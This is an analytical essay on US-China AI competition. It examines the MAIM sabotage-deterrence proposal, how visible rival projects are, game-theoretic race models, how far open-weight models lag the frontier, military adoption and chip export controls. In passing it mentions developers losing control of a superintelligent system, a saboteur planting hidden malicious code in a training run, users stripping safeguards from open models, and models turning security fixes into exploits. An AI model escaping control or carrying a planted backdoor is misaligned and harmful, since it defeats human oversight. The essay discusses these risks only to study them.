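Under MAD, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, and if its forces can survive, it has time to check what happened first. MAIM would have a state sabotage a rival's project before the rival has harmed it, based on a forecast of what the rival's computers will soon be able to do. The state would also have to hurry, because a finished superintelligence might be able to block the sabotage.

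Sabotaging a rival's superintelligence project would be a preventive attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write of "preventive sabotage". If the United States led, China would be the declining state in Fearon's model. It would expect its prospects to collapse within months, and in the model a peaceful settlement is hardest to reach when a state expects such a rapid collapse. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call such attacks preemptive in *The Manhattan Trap*, but they mean strikes on a project that has not yet produced the feared capability.

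The word "deterrence" partly fits the proposal, because if the threat of sabotage works, nobody has to carry it out. Like a missile silo, the threat is meant to deter by convincing a rival that its effort would fail. But a silo protects its owner without touching anyone else's territory, while a state that sabotages an AI project has to attack it in peacetime, inside a country that may not have attacked anyone.

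### Seeing how close the rival is

In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on advanced AI, with members willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In *Refining MAIM*, an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that such enforcement, like MAIM, depends on outsiders being able to see progress towards smarter-than-human AI and interrupt it in time.

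There is a fairly good case that states could detect a rival's superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman list energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers as signs that would be hard to hide. Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely, and doubts that American companies could keep Chinese spies out. He also argues that a transition to superintelligence lasting months or years would give China time to notice. A much faster transition might catch China unawares, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead.

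AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the objection that a rival's progress is hard to observe. Analysts can use satellite images to count a data centre's buildings and estimate their power supply, but not to tell whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or running thousands of automated researchers. A better algorithm may not need a new building. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A Chinese analyst who knows how many chips an American company owns could easily mistake what the company can build for what it is building, as many Americans did during the missile gap.

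A government that wants to know what the chips are doing therefore has to get inside the rival's networks or recruit informants among its staff. This raises Buchanan's problem, because the monitoring that is supposed to make MAIM stable would look to the rival like the first stage of sabotage.

Better security might not help either. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for an American project, which gains little if China can steal its research and keep pace, but which China may attack if it cannot. Isolating the work at a few heavily guarded sites would make theft harder, but an attacker would then need to hit fewer places. Delaney draws the odd but logical conclusion that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see what the companies are doing.

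Even perfect spying would show only what a system can do now. China might read every internal report and still misjudge how the system would affect Chinese missiles or the Chinese government. Delaney thinks forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than following its progress. He also reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese sceptics are wrong, China could be monitoring the wrong projects.

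### No obvious line to cross

No event in AI development shows as clearly as a nuclear explosion that someone has crossed a line. If an American company increases its computing power by 10 per cent a month, no single month looks alarming, but the company has about three times as much after a year and nearly ten times as much after two. Delaney calls this kind of advance salami slicing. It need not be intended to deceive, because companies also grow this way when business is good.

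Recursion is the most natural place to draw a line, but that line is blurred too. AI systems already help with AI research, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible in the work coding agents now do. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from fully autonomous research. That distinction is clear in principle, but it would be hard to apply if a company cut its engineers' involvement from half the decisions to a tenth and then to almost none, because a foreign spy would have to say at what point China should attack.

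Defenders of MAIM answer that a threat can work without a precise red line. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has announced exactly what a jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that NATO would never respond. A state could also show its limits by escalating in steps, starting with a small cyberattack and leaving time to negotiate.

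The answer is reasonable for a threat of limited action, because a mistake would lose only one aircraft, and each military has had decades to learn what the other tolerates. It is weaker for AI. Washington would learn from the first small cyberattack that it had gone too far for Beijing, but American engineers would also learn how China had got in and would close that route. China might therefore hesitate to use its best access for a warning. American officials would also have to decide whether the attack was a warning, ordinary crime or the start of a war.

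### What sabotage would achieve

Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. The methods he lists range from cyberattacks and covert damage, such as paying local criminals to cut cables, to assassinating researchers, missile strikes and tactical nuclear weapons. The last is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the United States and could set back AI development by years. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the methods near the end of the list.

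The milder methods might still be quite effective. The most advanced chips are concentrated in a few places, which makes them vulnerable. A saboteur could also hide malicious code in a training run, or merely claim to have done so. The owner would then have to wonder whether to trust the model with the military work on which a decisive advantage would depend.

To guard against sabotage, the United States could bury its data centres or spread training over many sites. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would work. They cite sources that disagree, including Abecassis, the proposal itself, and a commentary on it by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. A missile would do more lasting damage to the hardware than a cyberattack, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy elsewhere, and the researchers would still know how they made it.

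Each successive attack would probably cause a shorter delay. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given system every year, an attack that destroyed three-quarters of a project's chips would delay it by two years at most. Even if the project never replaced the chips, the remaining quarter would be enough by then. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, and by that point an attacker would have far too many targets.

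The length of the delay also matters less than its effect on the lead. If the United States is a year ahead and China delays it by six months, the lead falls to six months. If the United States then does the same to China, the lead returns to a year. China would gain only if American developers were more exposed than its own, or if Washington agreed to stop. Russia would have less to lose from this exchange because it has no comparable AI industry, and Delaney thinks it may have more reason to attack than China does.

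A defended data centre would also threaten a rival in the way Jervis's missile shield does. An American company might put its computers underground to protect its customers and its investment. But under MAIM, each side's safety depends on being able to sabotage the other's project, so China would see the construction as preparation for a bid for superintelligence that it could not stop. It would then have a reason to attack before the company finished building.

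### Threatening a nuclear power

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands, so a Chinese threat to sabotage an American project would be credible only to the extent that China is willing to face American retaliation.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why leaders might not attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so many policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's programme may not be feasible. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They cite a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, alongside the article by Wildeford and Delaney. Delaney mentions China's record of issuing "final warnings" that came to nothing. That record would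 not help China convince Washington.

China could also try to catch up. If it could steal or copy each advance soon enough, the American lead would be reversible and China would have no reason to risk an attack. The Soviet Union responded to the American atomic monopoly this way. The comparison may overstate China's chances, because China has fewer advanced chips than the United States and might not be able to compete even with a stolen model.

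Katzke and Futerman think an attack is more likely than this suggests. They argue that a government might expect a limited attack not to escalate, particularly if it used conventional weapons or a cyberattack, and that having a non-nuclear option makes attacking more tempting. They cite a wargame of a race to advanced AI in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Such games are as weak a guide to real governments as the ones in which language models played the leaders, but they show that people given the assumptions of the race can reason their way to violence.

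Whether leaders would attack a rival's project depends heavily on whether they believe in superintelligence. Suppose Chinese leaders consider American domination and nuclear war equally bad, and think an attack on the American project would have a 40 per cent chance of preventing domination and a 10 per cent risk of causing nuclear war. If they put the chance that the project will end in domination at 50 per cent, attacking would reduce that risk by 20 percentage points, so they would attack. If they put it at only 10 per cent, attacking would reduce it by just four points, and they would hold back.

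Disbelief in superintelligence makes the threat of sabotage less credible, but it also makes an attack less likely. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race could make China more aware of the risks of racing. That might strengthen deterrence, but it would also give Chinese leaders more reason to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja dispute the claim that states will lack the foresight to act, and expect national security officials to understand the stakes. They may well be right about the officials, but political leaders would have to order an attack, and the evidence on whether they understand the stakes is ambiguous. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, but a leader can say that while thinking mainly of jobs, chips and drones.

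Disbelief might also vanish quickly. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival's leading AI was visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting, as they might over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

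He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

Delaney's figures also imply a 17 per cent chance, which he does not spell out, that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That is two such outcomes for every three in which the attacks lead to restraint. Some of them would fall well short of war, since Washington might repair the damage and carry on. But a nuclear deterrent that failed that often when tested would be alarming.

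The figures are one researcher's judgement, and moving all three up or down by ten points gives a result anywhere from 15 to 39 per cent. They also leave out cases where deterrence works. Delaney's second figure covers only attacks that happen, though he recognises that the United States might choose not to race because it expected an attack.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

A state that expects to win the race has to decide whether winning is worth the danger. Katzke and Futerman approach this question by accepting two assumptions held by people who favour racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They argue that no state should want to race if those assumptions hold.

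They point to three dangers, all very serious if the system is powerful enough to justify the race. Rivals that understand the stakes may go to war to stop the project. The developers may lose control of a system that is assumed to be stronger than any army. If they keep control, a company, an official or a small group would hold decisive power inside their own country, which could end American democracy as surely as a Chinese victory would.

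Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Jervis's stag hunt. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The table uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers to show what one state gets in each case, and the rival faces the same choice.

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
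| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would be better off if neither did. Changing one number can turn the first game into the second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 12 | 1 |

The disagreement is therefore about what a state would gain by racing alone. Suppose a safe victory is worth 15 and losing control is worth nothing. If a government puts the risk of losing control at 20 per cent, racing alone is worth 12, as in the second table. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint only if the risk is above a third. Two governments with identical interests could be playing different games because their scientists disagree about the risk. If either thinks the risk is low, it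 will race, and the other will then have reason to race too.

This makes Katzke and Futerman's conclusion less secure than it looks. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but say that the assumptions behind the race make it more likely. That is plausible, since a decisive lead requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time for safety work. But a leader who believed in the rapid progress and not in the danger would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The other two dangers might not change that leader's mind, particularly the concentration of power, which could appeal to the person who would hold it.

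Katzke and Futerman also argue that a trust dilemma needs only imperfect verification, because neither side wants to cheat a partner that is holding back. In their table, holding back is the better choice if a state thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. This threshold is low because they score being left behind only one point worse than racing together. If being left behind scored −50 instead of 0, the state would need to be about 86 per cent confident that its rival would hold back.

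Another of their examples, meant to show how a state that cares only about its survival would reason, is just as demanding. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. Restraint would become the better choice only if the United States were at least 90 per cent confident that China would not build it. Jervis's point about the danger of misplaced trust applies fully here, because a state that believes it could lose everything will not accept even an 11 per cent chance that its rival will build superintelligence.

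Sabotage could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If a state that raced alone had an even chance of losing its project to sabotage, and received a payoff of 1 when it did, the expected payoff from racing alone would fall from 12 to 6.5, and mutual restraint would again be better. This is probably the most favourable reading of the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues. Katzke and Futerman think such enforcement would hardly be necessary, because leaders who understood the danger of war would restrain themselves. Their argument depends on leaders accepting their view of the danger. The sabotage would also have to avoid starting a war itself.

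### How knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

MAIM depends on rivals being able to watch each other, but information can make an AI race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, showed this with a mathematical model. Katzke and Futerman cite the paper, as do Rendall and colleagues.

Each team in the model has a level of skill and chooses a level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus precautions wins. The chance of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's level of precautions. The danger tends to rise with more teams, greater hostility between them, and knowledge of their own or their rivals' skill.

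In a version with two teams, suppose each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each would find a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, each chooses a precaution level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

When both teams know both levels of skill, the leader can take precautions only as large as its lead, because with any more the other team could win by taking none. A leader that is 0.1 ahead has to accept a 90 per cent chance of disaster. The average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster rises to about 67 per cent. Less hostility reduces the danger, but more information still increases it. If each team considers a rival's victory only half as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster rises from zero with no information to about 42 per cent with full information.

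Information is harmful when two teams are closely matched, because they learn exactly how much safety they have to give up. It helps when one team is far ahead, because the leader can see that it has time to be careful. In the more hostile version, the lead is big enough for information to help about a quarter of the time.

The model assumes that everyone is already racing and that nobody can attack or negotiate, so it offers little evidence against inspections to confirm that neither side has started. It is more relevant to an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and use part of that lead for safety. The model supports him up to a point, since a leader with a large known lead can take more precautions.

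But a large lead would also frighten China into attacking. Katzke and Futerman note that China might leave American data centres alone if it thought it had a good chance of winning, but this would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. In a race, a narrower lead therefore makes an attack less likely but an accident more likely.

### Whether China is racing

All of this assumes two states determined to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be one. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to build superintelligence before the United States. In a note, they acknowledge an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

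Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations tied to the United States. Technology companies do much of the lobbying. Some people probably believe this story, while others may be inflating the threat to avoid regulation or win support. The Air Force had similar reasons for its high estimates of Soviet missiles. American policy has not been consistent with an all-out race either, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

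Public behaviour is limited evidence, because a government with a secret project would also try to look uninterested. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a project would be hard to hide, which makes a secret project less likely, but their argument would apply mainly to the largest data centres and not to research on new methods.

If Rendall and colleagues are right, their finding also weakens the claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. A Chinese leadership that does not take superintelligence seriously enough to race for it is unlikely to risk a war to stop someone else from building it. Until Chinese leaders changed their minds, the United States would have little reason to fear sabotage, and so little to deter it.

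American talk of a race could lead China to start racing. Advocates of an American project have said openly that it should give democracies military superiority, and Katzke and Futerman point out that such statements give China and Russia a clear reason to worry. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is doing so. China's first large secret project would then seem to confirm what American officials had already been saying about a race.

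## Open-weight models and the spread of AI compared with nuclear weapons

A state has less reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if it expects to have something similar within months. Companies already give away fairly advanced open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable computers can run the models. By contrast, only nine states have nuclear weapons, more than eighty years after the first test. This difference affects how long a lead in AI can last and who has reason to fear it.

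### What it takes to catch up

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, in very large numbers for training and smaller numbers for use |
| Visibility | Test explosions, reactors and enrichment plants are hard to hide | Large data centres are easy to see, but their work is not |
| Civilian use | Mostly power, medicine and research | Almost any office, factory or laboratory |
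| Theft and copying | A thief with the design still has to make the material | A copied model works as soon as it is on suitable computers |
| Cost | Billions of dollars for a weapons programme | Large sums to train a leading model, little or nothing to download an open one |
| Holders | Nine states | A few companies at the frontier, and anyone at all for open-weight models |

A trained AI model is a file, so whoever copies it has the finished product. A state that copies a bomb design still has to produce the fissile material. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of the isotope a bomb needs, and weapons designers want about 90 per cent, so the state has to build a large plant to concentrate it, or a reactor to make plutonium instead. Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb.

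Advanced chips are scarce too, but a small leak of chips matters much less than a small leak of plutonium, a few kilograms of which are enough for a bomb. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions allegations that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. If each server cost $300,000 and held eight chips, the shipments contained about 67,000 chips, which would matter a great deal to a single Chinese laboratory. But *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million chips devoted to AI. The smuggled chips would be little more than 1 per cent of that.

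AI's many civilian uses make it harder to inspect than nuclear technology. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's other forces. To find out what an AI model is for, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which would expose commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that rivals will hear about breakthroughs quickly, because companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise them. If both points are right, a government will usually know that its rival has a powerful model but seldom know what the rival's military is doing with it. That would put AI in the more dangerous half of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive forces look alike.

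### How far open models lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch compares models using an index that combines results from many tests. For each day in the 2026 period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

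The four-month estimate of the lag is generous to the open models. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results, and it counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag would be six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

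Epoch AI thinks its estimate may still be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers try harder to raise their scores on public ones, and the leading closed companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a gap of four months into one of nearly eight.

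AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In long simulated attacks, it did only as well as a model nearly seven months older.

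AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Early signs suggest that they are taking a while to catch up. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. The article suggests that distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one, may explain the shortfall. If so, distillation may close the gap faster on everyday work than on the hardest tasks, which a military might care about most.

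In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Most of the estimates fall between four and eight months.

They are also a rough guide to how far China is behind, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese. But Chinese companies may have better unreleased models, and neither country's armed forces necessarily use its newest models.

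### From models to forces

Before a military can fight with an open-weight model it has downloaded, it has to connect the model to its sensors, radios and weapons, protect it from intruders, train people to use it and rewrite its procedures. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on this assimilation. He compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

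Michael Horowitz argued in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a state adopting a new way of fighting needs enough money and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Nuclear weapons require a great deal of money but relatively little reorganisation, while aircraft carriers require a lot of both. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 the Japanese and American navies were making better use of carriers. An open-weight model removes much of the cost of developing AI, but armed forces still have to reorganise to use it, so on Horowitz's reasoning the benefits should go mainly to those that are best at changing.

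The United States has more practice than China because it has already used Maven in a war, and the PLA's complaints about its own officers suggest that the PLA would find it hard to reorganise. But the chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship shows that a military can hand out software quickly without learning to use it.

The leader's exclusive period is the time during which it alone has forces equipped with a given level of AI. It equals

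*L* + *F*<sub>r</sub> − *F*<sub>l</sub>,

where *L* is the rival's lag in getting an equivalent model, *F*<sub>r</sub> is the time the rival then needs to field it, and *F*<sub>l</sub> is the leader's own fielding time.

Suppose the rival gets the model 4 months after the leader, and the leader needs 18 months to field it while the rival needs 24. The leader's forces are ready in month 18 and the rival's in month 28, so the exclusive period is 10 months. If the rival needs only 12 months, its forces are ready in month 16, 2 months before the leader's.

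| Rival's lag in models | Rival fields in 12 months | Rival fields in 18 months | Rival fields in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Rival is first by 2 months | Leader is alone for 4 months | Leader is alone for 10 months |
| 8 months | Leader is alone for 2 months | Leader is alone for 8 months | Leader is alone for 14 months |

Doubling the lag from 4 months to 8 adds 4 months to the leader's exclusive period, while halving the rival's fielding time from 24 months to 12 shortens that period by 12 months. A government that wants to keep its military advantage may therefore gain more from reforming its own procurement and training than from guarding its models.

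The fielding times are invented, and real forces do not become ready on a single day. But in the first row, the leader's model is 18 months old when its forces are ready to use it, and anyone could have had an equivalent for 14 of those months. The leader could update the model more often, but it would have to test each update or trust weapons to untested software.

Some military advantages could take much longer to copy than a model. Fearon suggests that AI's most important military effects may depend on which country uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient. That would require solving political and organisational problems that a better model does not solve.

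### The effects of a temporary lead

A state that expects to catch up quickly should have less reason to attack the leader. If China expects to match a new American capability 10 months after the United States fields it, even an attack that stopped the Americans altogether would spare China only 10 months of being behind. Vaynman and Volpe expect leads in AI to be too brief and uncertain to encourage dramatic attempts to change the international order. Pruet and colleagues think the incentive to attack depends on how suddenly AI's benefits arrive. The state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits grow gradually, but it has a stronger incentive to attack if a small lead quickly becomes decisive.

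A temporary lead puts more pressure on the leader, as in Powell's account of the temporarily strong state. With 10 months of exclusive advantage, a government could spend six months negotiating over Taiwan and still have four to use its advantage if the talks failed. With seven months, the same talks would leave only one month, giving the government a reason to set an early deadline or skip them. With only a few weeks, it could do little of use with the advantage. The danger may therefore be greatest when a lead is long enough to exploit but too short to leave time for talks.

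The leader might also keep renewing its lead. Suppose the United States fields a new generation of AI-equipped forces every 10 months, and China needs 10 months to match each one. Each American advantage is temporary, but China is always a generation behind. China could tolerate that gap if each generation brought only slightly better logistics, but not if one might let the United States find China's missiles.

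Fast diffusion also brings in actors that neither government controls. AISI stresses that a company cannot recall an open-weight model or monitor its use, and that users can remove its safeguards. The models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, AISI estimates that a long attempt at a simulated cyberattack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

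A state can threaten another state with retaliation because it knows where that state's cities and forces are, but it may not even be able to identify a small group using a downloaded model. Fearon worries more about AI helping such groups make biological or chemical weapons than about a great power using AI to disarm another. A criminal could also cause trouble between states by using a Chinese open model to break into an American military network during a crisis, because American investigators might recognise the model and wrongly blame the Chinese government.

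Agreements between two governments also become weaker as more actors are able to build the technology. If two parties each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise not to build something, and their choices are independent, the chance that neither builds it is 81 per cent. With ten such parties, it falls to 35 per cent. The United States and China may also be less willing to give up something they expect others to have within a year. For now the two governments have more control than this suggests, because the companies with the best closed models are mostly American and those with the best open ones are mostly Chinese. Beijing could restrict future releases, but not the models people have already downloaded.

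### Why the same model does not make rivals equal

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2 per cent of China's. Fearon notes that before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been basically helpless against a determined great power unless it had a great-power ally. Its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they do not help it invade as long as some North Korean weapons would survive and destroy cities in return. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which size and strength help decide, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome.

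In military AI, the outcome still depends mostly on which side is stronger. If two states have the same AI model but one has ten times as many chips, it can run about ten times as many copies, and it may also have better data and more weapons for the model to direct. In the earlier model of software flaws, suppose each state's systems contain 100 flaws, and the state with more chips can find 90 in any system while its rival can find 50. If both repair every flaw they find in their own systems, the stronger state can still use 45 flaws against the weaker one, which can use only five in return. A copy of the best American model would protect North Korea far less than its missiles do.

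Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how much AI output a country's computers can sustain at a given quality. That would be a better guide to military power than the number of countries with access to a model, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in persuading governments that computing power matters.

Karl Mueller, however, suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI may help make societies vulnerable enough to create dynamics somewhat like those of nuclear weapons. A poor state with AI-designed pathogens might threaten mass death without a large army. But a contagious disease could also spread to the state's own people, which would make the threat less credible than a threat to use missiles.

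A large advantage in computing might also undermine the nuclear forces that make rivals equal. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040 the science would be about a century ahead of today's, and submarines still on order might be detectable before their first patrols. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows why a weaker state might not feel safe just because it can download its rival's older models.

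### Chip controls and the fear of staying behind

The US government is trying to slow China's AI development mainly by restricting its access to advanced chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on data centres abroad. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* links the rule to concern that Chinese companies could rent Nvidia's advanced chips in Southeast Asia without importing any.

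Under the rule described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies from certain countries, including China and Russia, access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips provide. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes these countries as arms-embargoed nations. Exporters also need licences for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced.

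The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so it should restrict training more than use. Developers need thousands of chips working closely together to train a leading model. But a company running a finished open-weight model could spread the work over several unconnected sites with a few hundred chips each.

The command, surveillance and targeting systems that the PLA wants need chips. But a program that finds vehicles in satellite images needs far fewer chips than training a leading model, and China makes some AI chips itself. American controls are therefore more likely to limit how widely the PLA uses AI, and how good its models are, than to deny it AI altogether. A single chip can also switch between civilian and military work. The new rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos. Mint reports that the Commerce Department does not consider these an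 equal security risk.

American policy is also inconsistent. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to speed up approval of H200 chip sales to China. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in the week of the new rule that the United States might sell China Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

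In theory, chip controls could calm the rivalry by making the American lead last longer. If they added 8 months to China's lag in the earlier example, the exclusive period would grow from 10 months to 18. Washington would feel less pressure to use its advantage quickly and could spend more time on safety. But there is little sign that controls have delayed Chinese models that much. The United States has restricted advanced chip sales to China since October 2022, and the leading open models, most of them Chinese, still trail by only months. Vaynman and Volpe think the controls appear too weak to prevent rough parity. The lag is an imperfect test of the controls, since China might have caught up completely without them, and it does not measure how many copies of a model each country can run.

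Controls could also convince China that it will never catch up, which would put it in the position of Fearon's declining state. Its security minister was already calling for self-reliance in chips in September. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and it could retaliate by letting the suspension expire later that month. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls".

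So far the rivalry has intensified in trade, and nothing in the Chinese response suggests that the chip rule made Beijing more afraid of a disarming strike. Two days after the rule came out, Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen. After their talks, China reported that both sides had promised more cooperation on AI. Xi had reason to stay friendly, since Beijing sees Trump as a check on American officials who want tougher controls.

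American export controls on chips seem to have done more to alarm China than to extend the American lead. How much more they alarm China will depend on what its leaders expect. If they can count on buying each generation of chips three years late, they can plan around a steady disadvantage. If they think Washington might cut them off completely, they have reason to build a separate chip industry, whatever Trump says about Blackwell chips.

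Cutting China off completely from advanced chips could also raise the risk of war over Taiwan. A war there would deprive China of some of the chips it wants to buy. The more of those chips Washington withholds, the less China would lose if the war destroyed Taiwan's factories.

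## American and Chinese attempts at agreement on military AI

While the United States was tightening its chip controls in the autumn of 2026, American and Chinese officials were discussing how to keep AI from causing a war between their countries. The two governments have put little in writing, and the more specific ideas come from researchers.

### What the leaders put in writing

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers only that decision, so either country can still use AI to detect attacks, search for the other's missiles or advise its leaders. Saalman considers the principle an important point of convergence but also sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style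 safeguards for AI risks*. They can do that without violating the principle, which was easy to endorse because few leaders want to hand over control of their nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Trump told reporters that they had covered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", but they signed nothing, as The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports.

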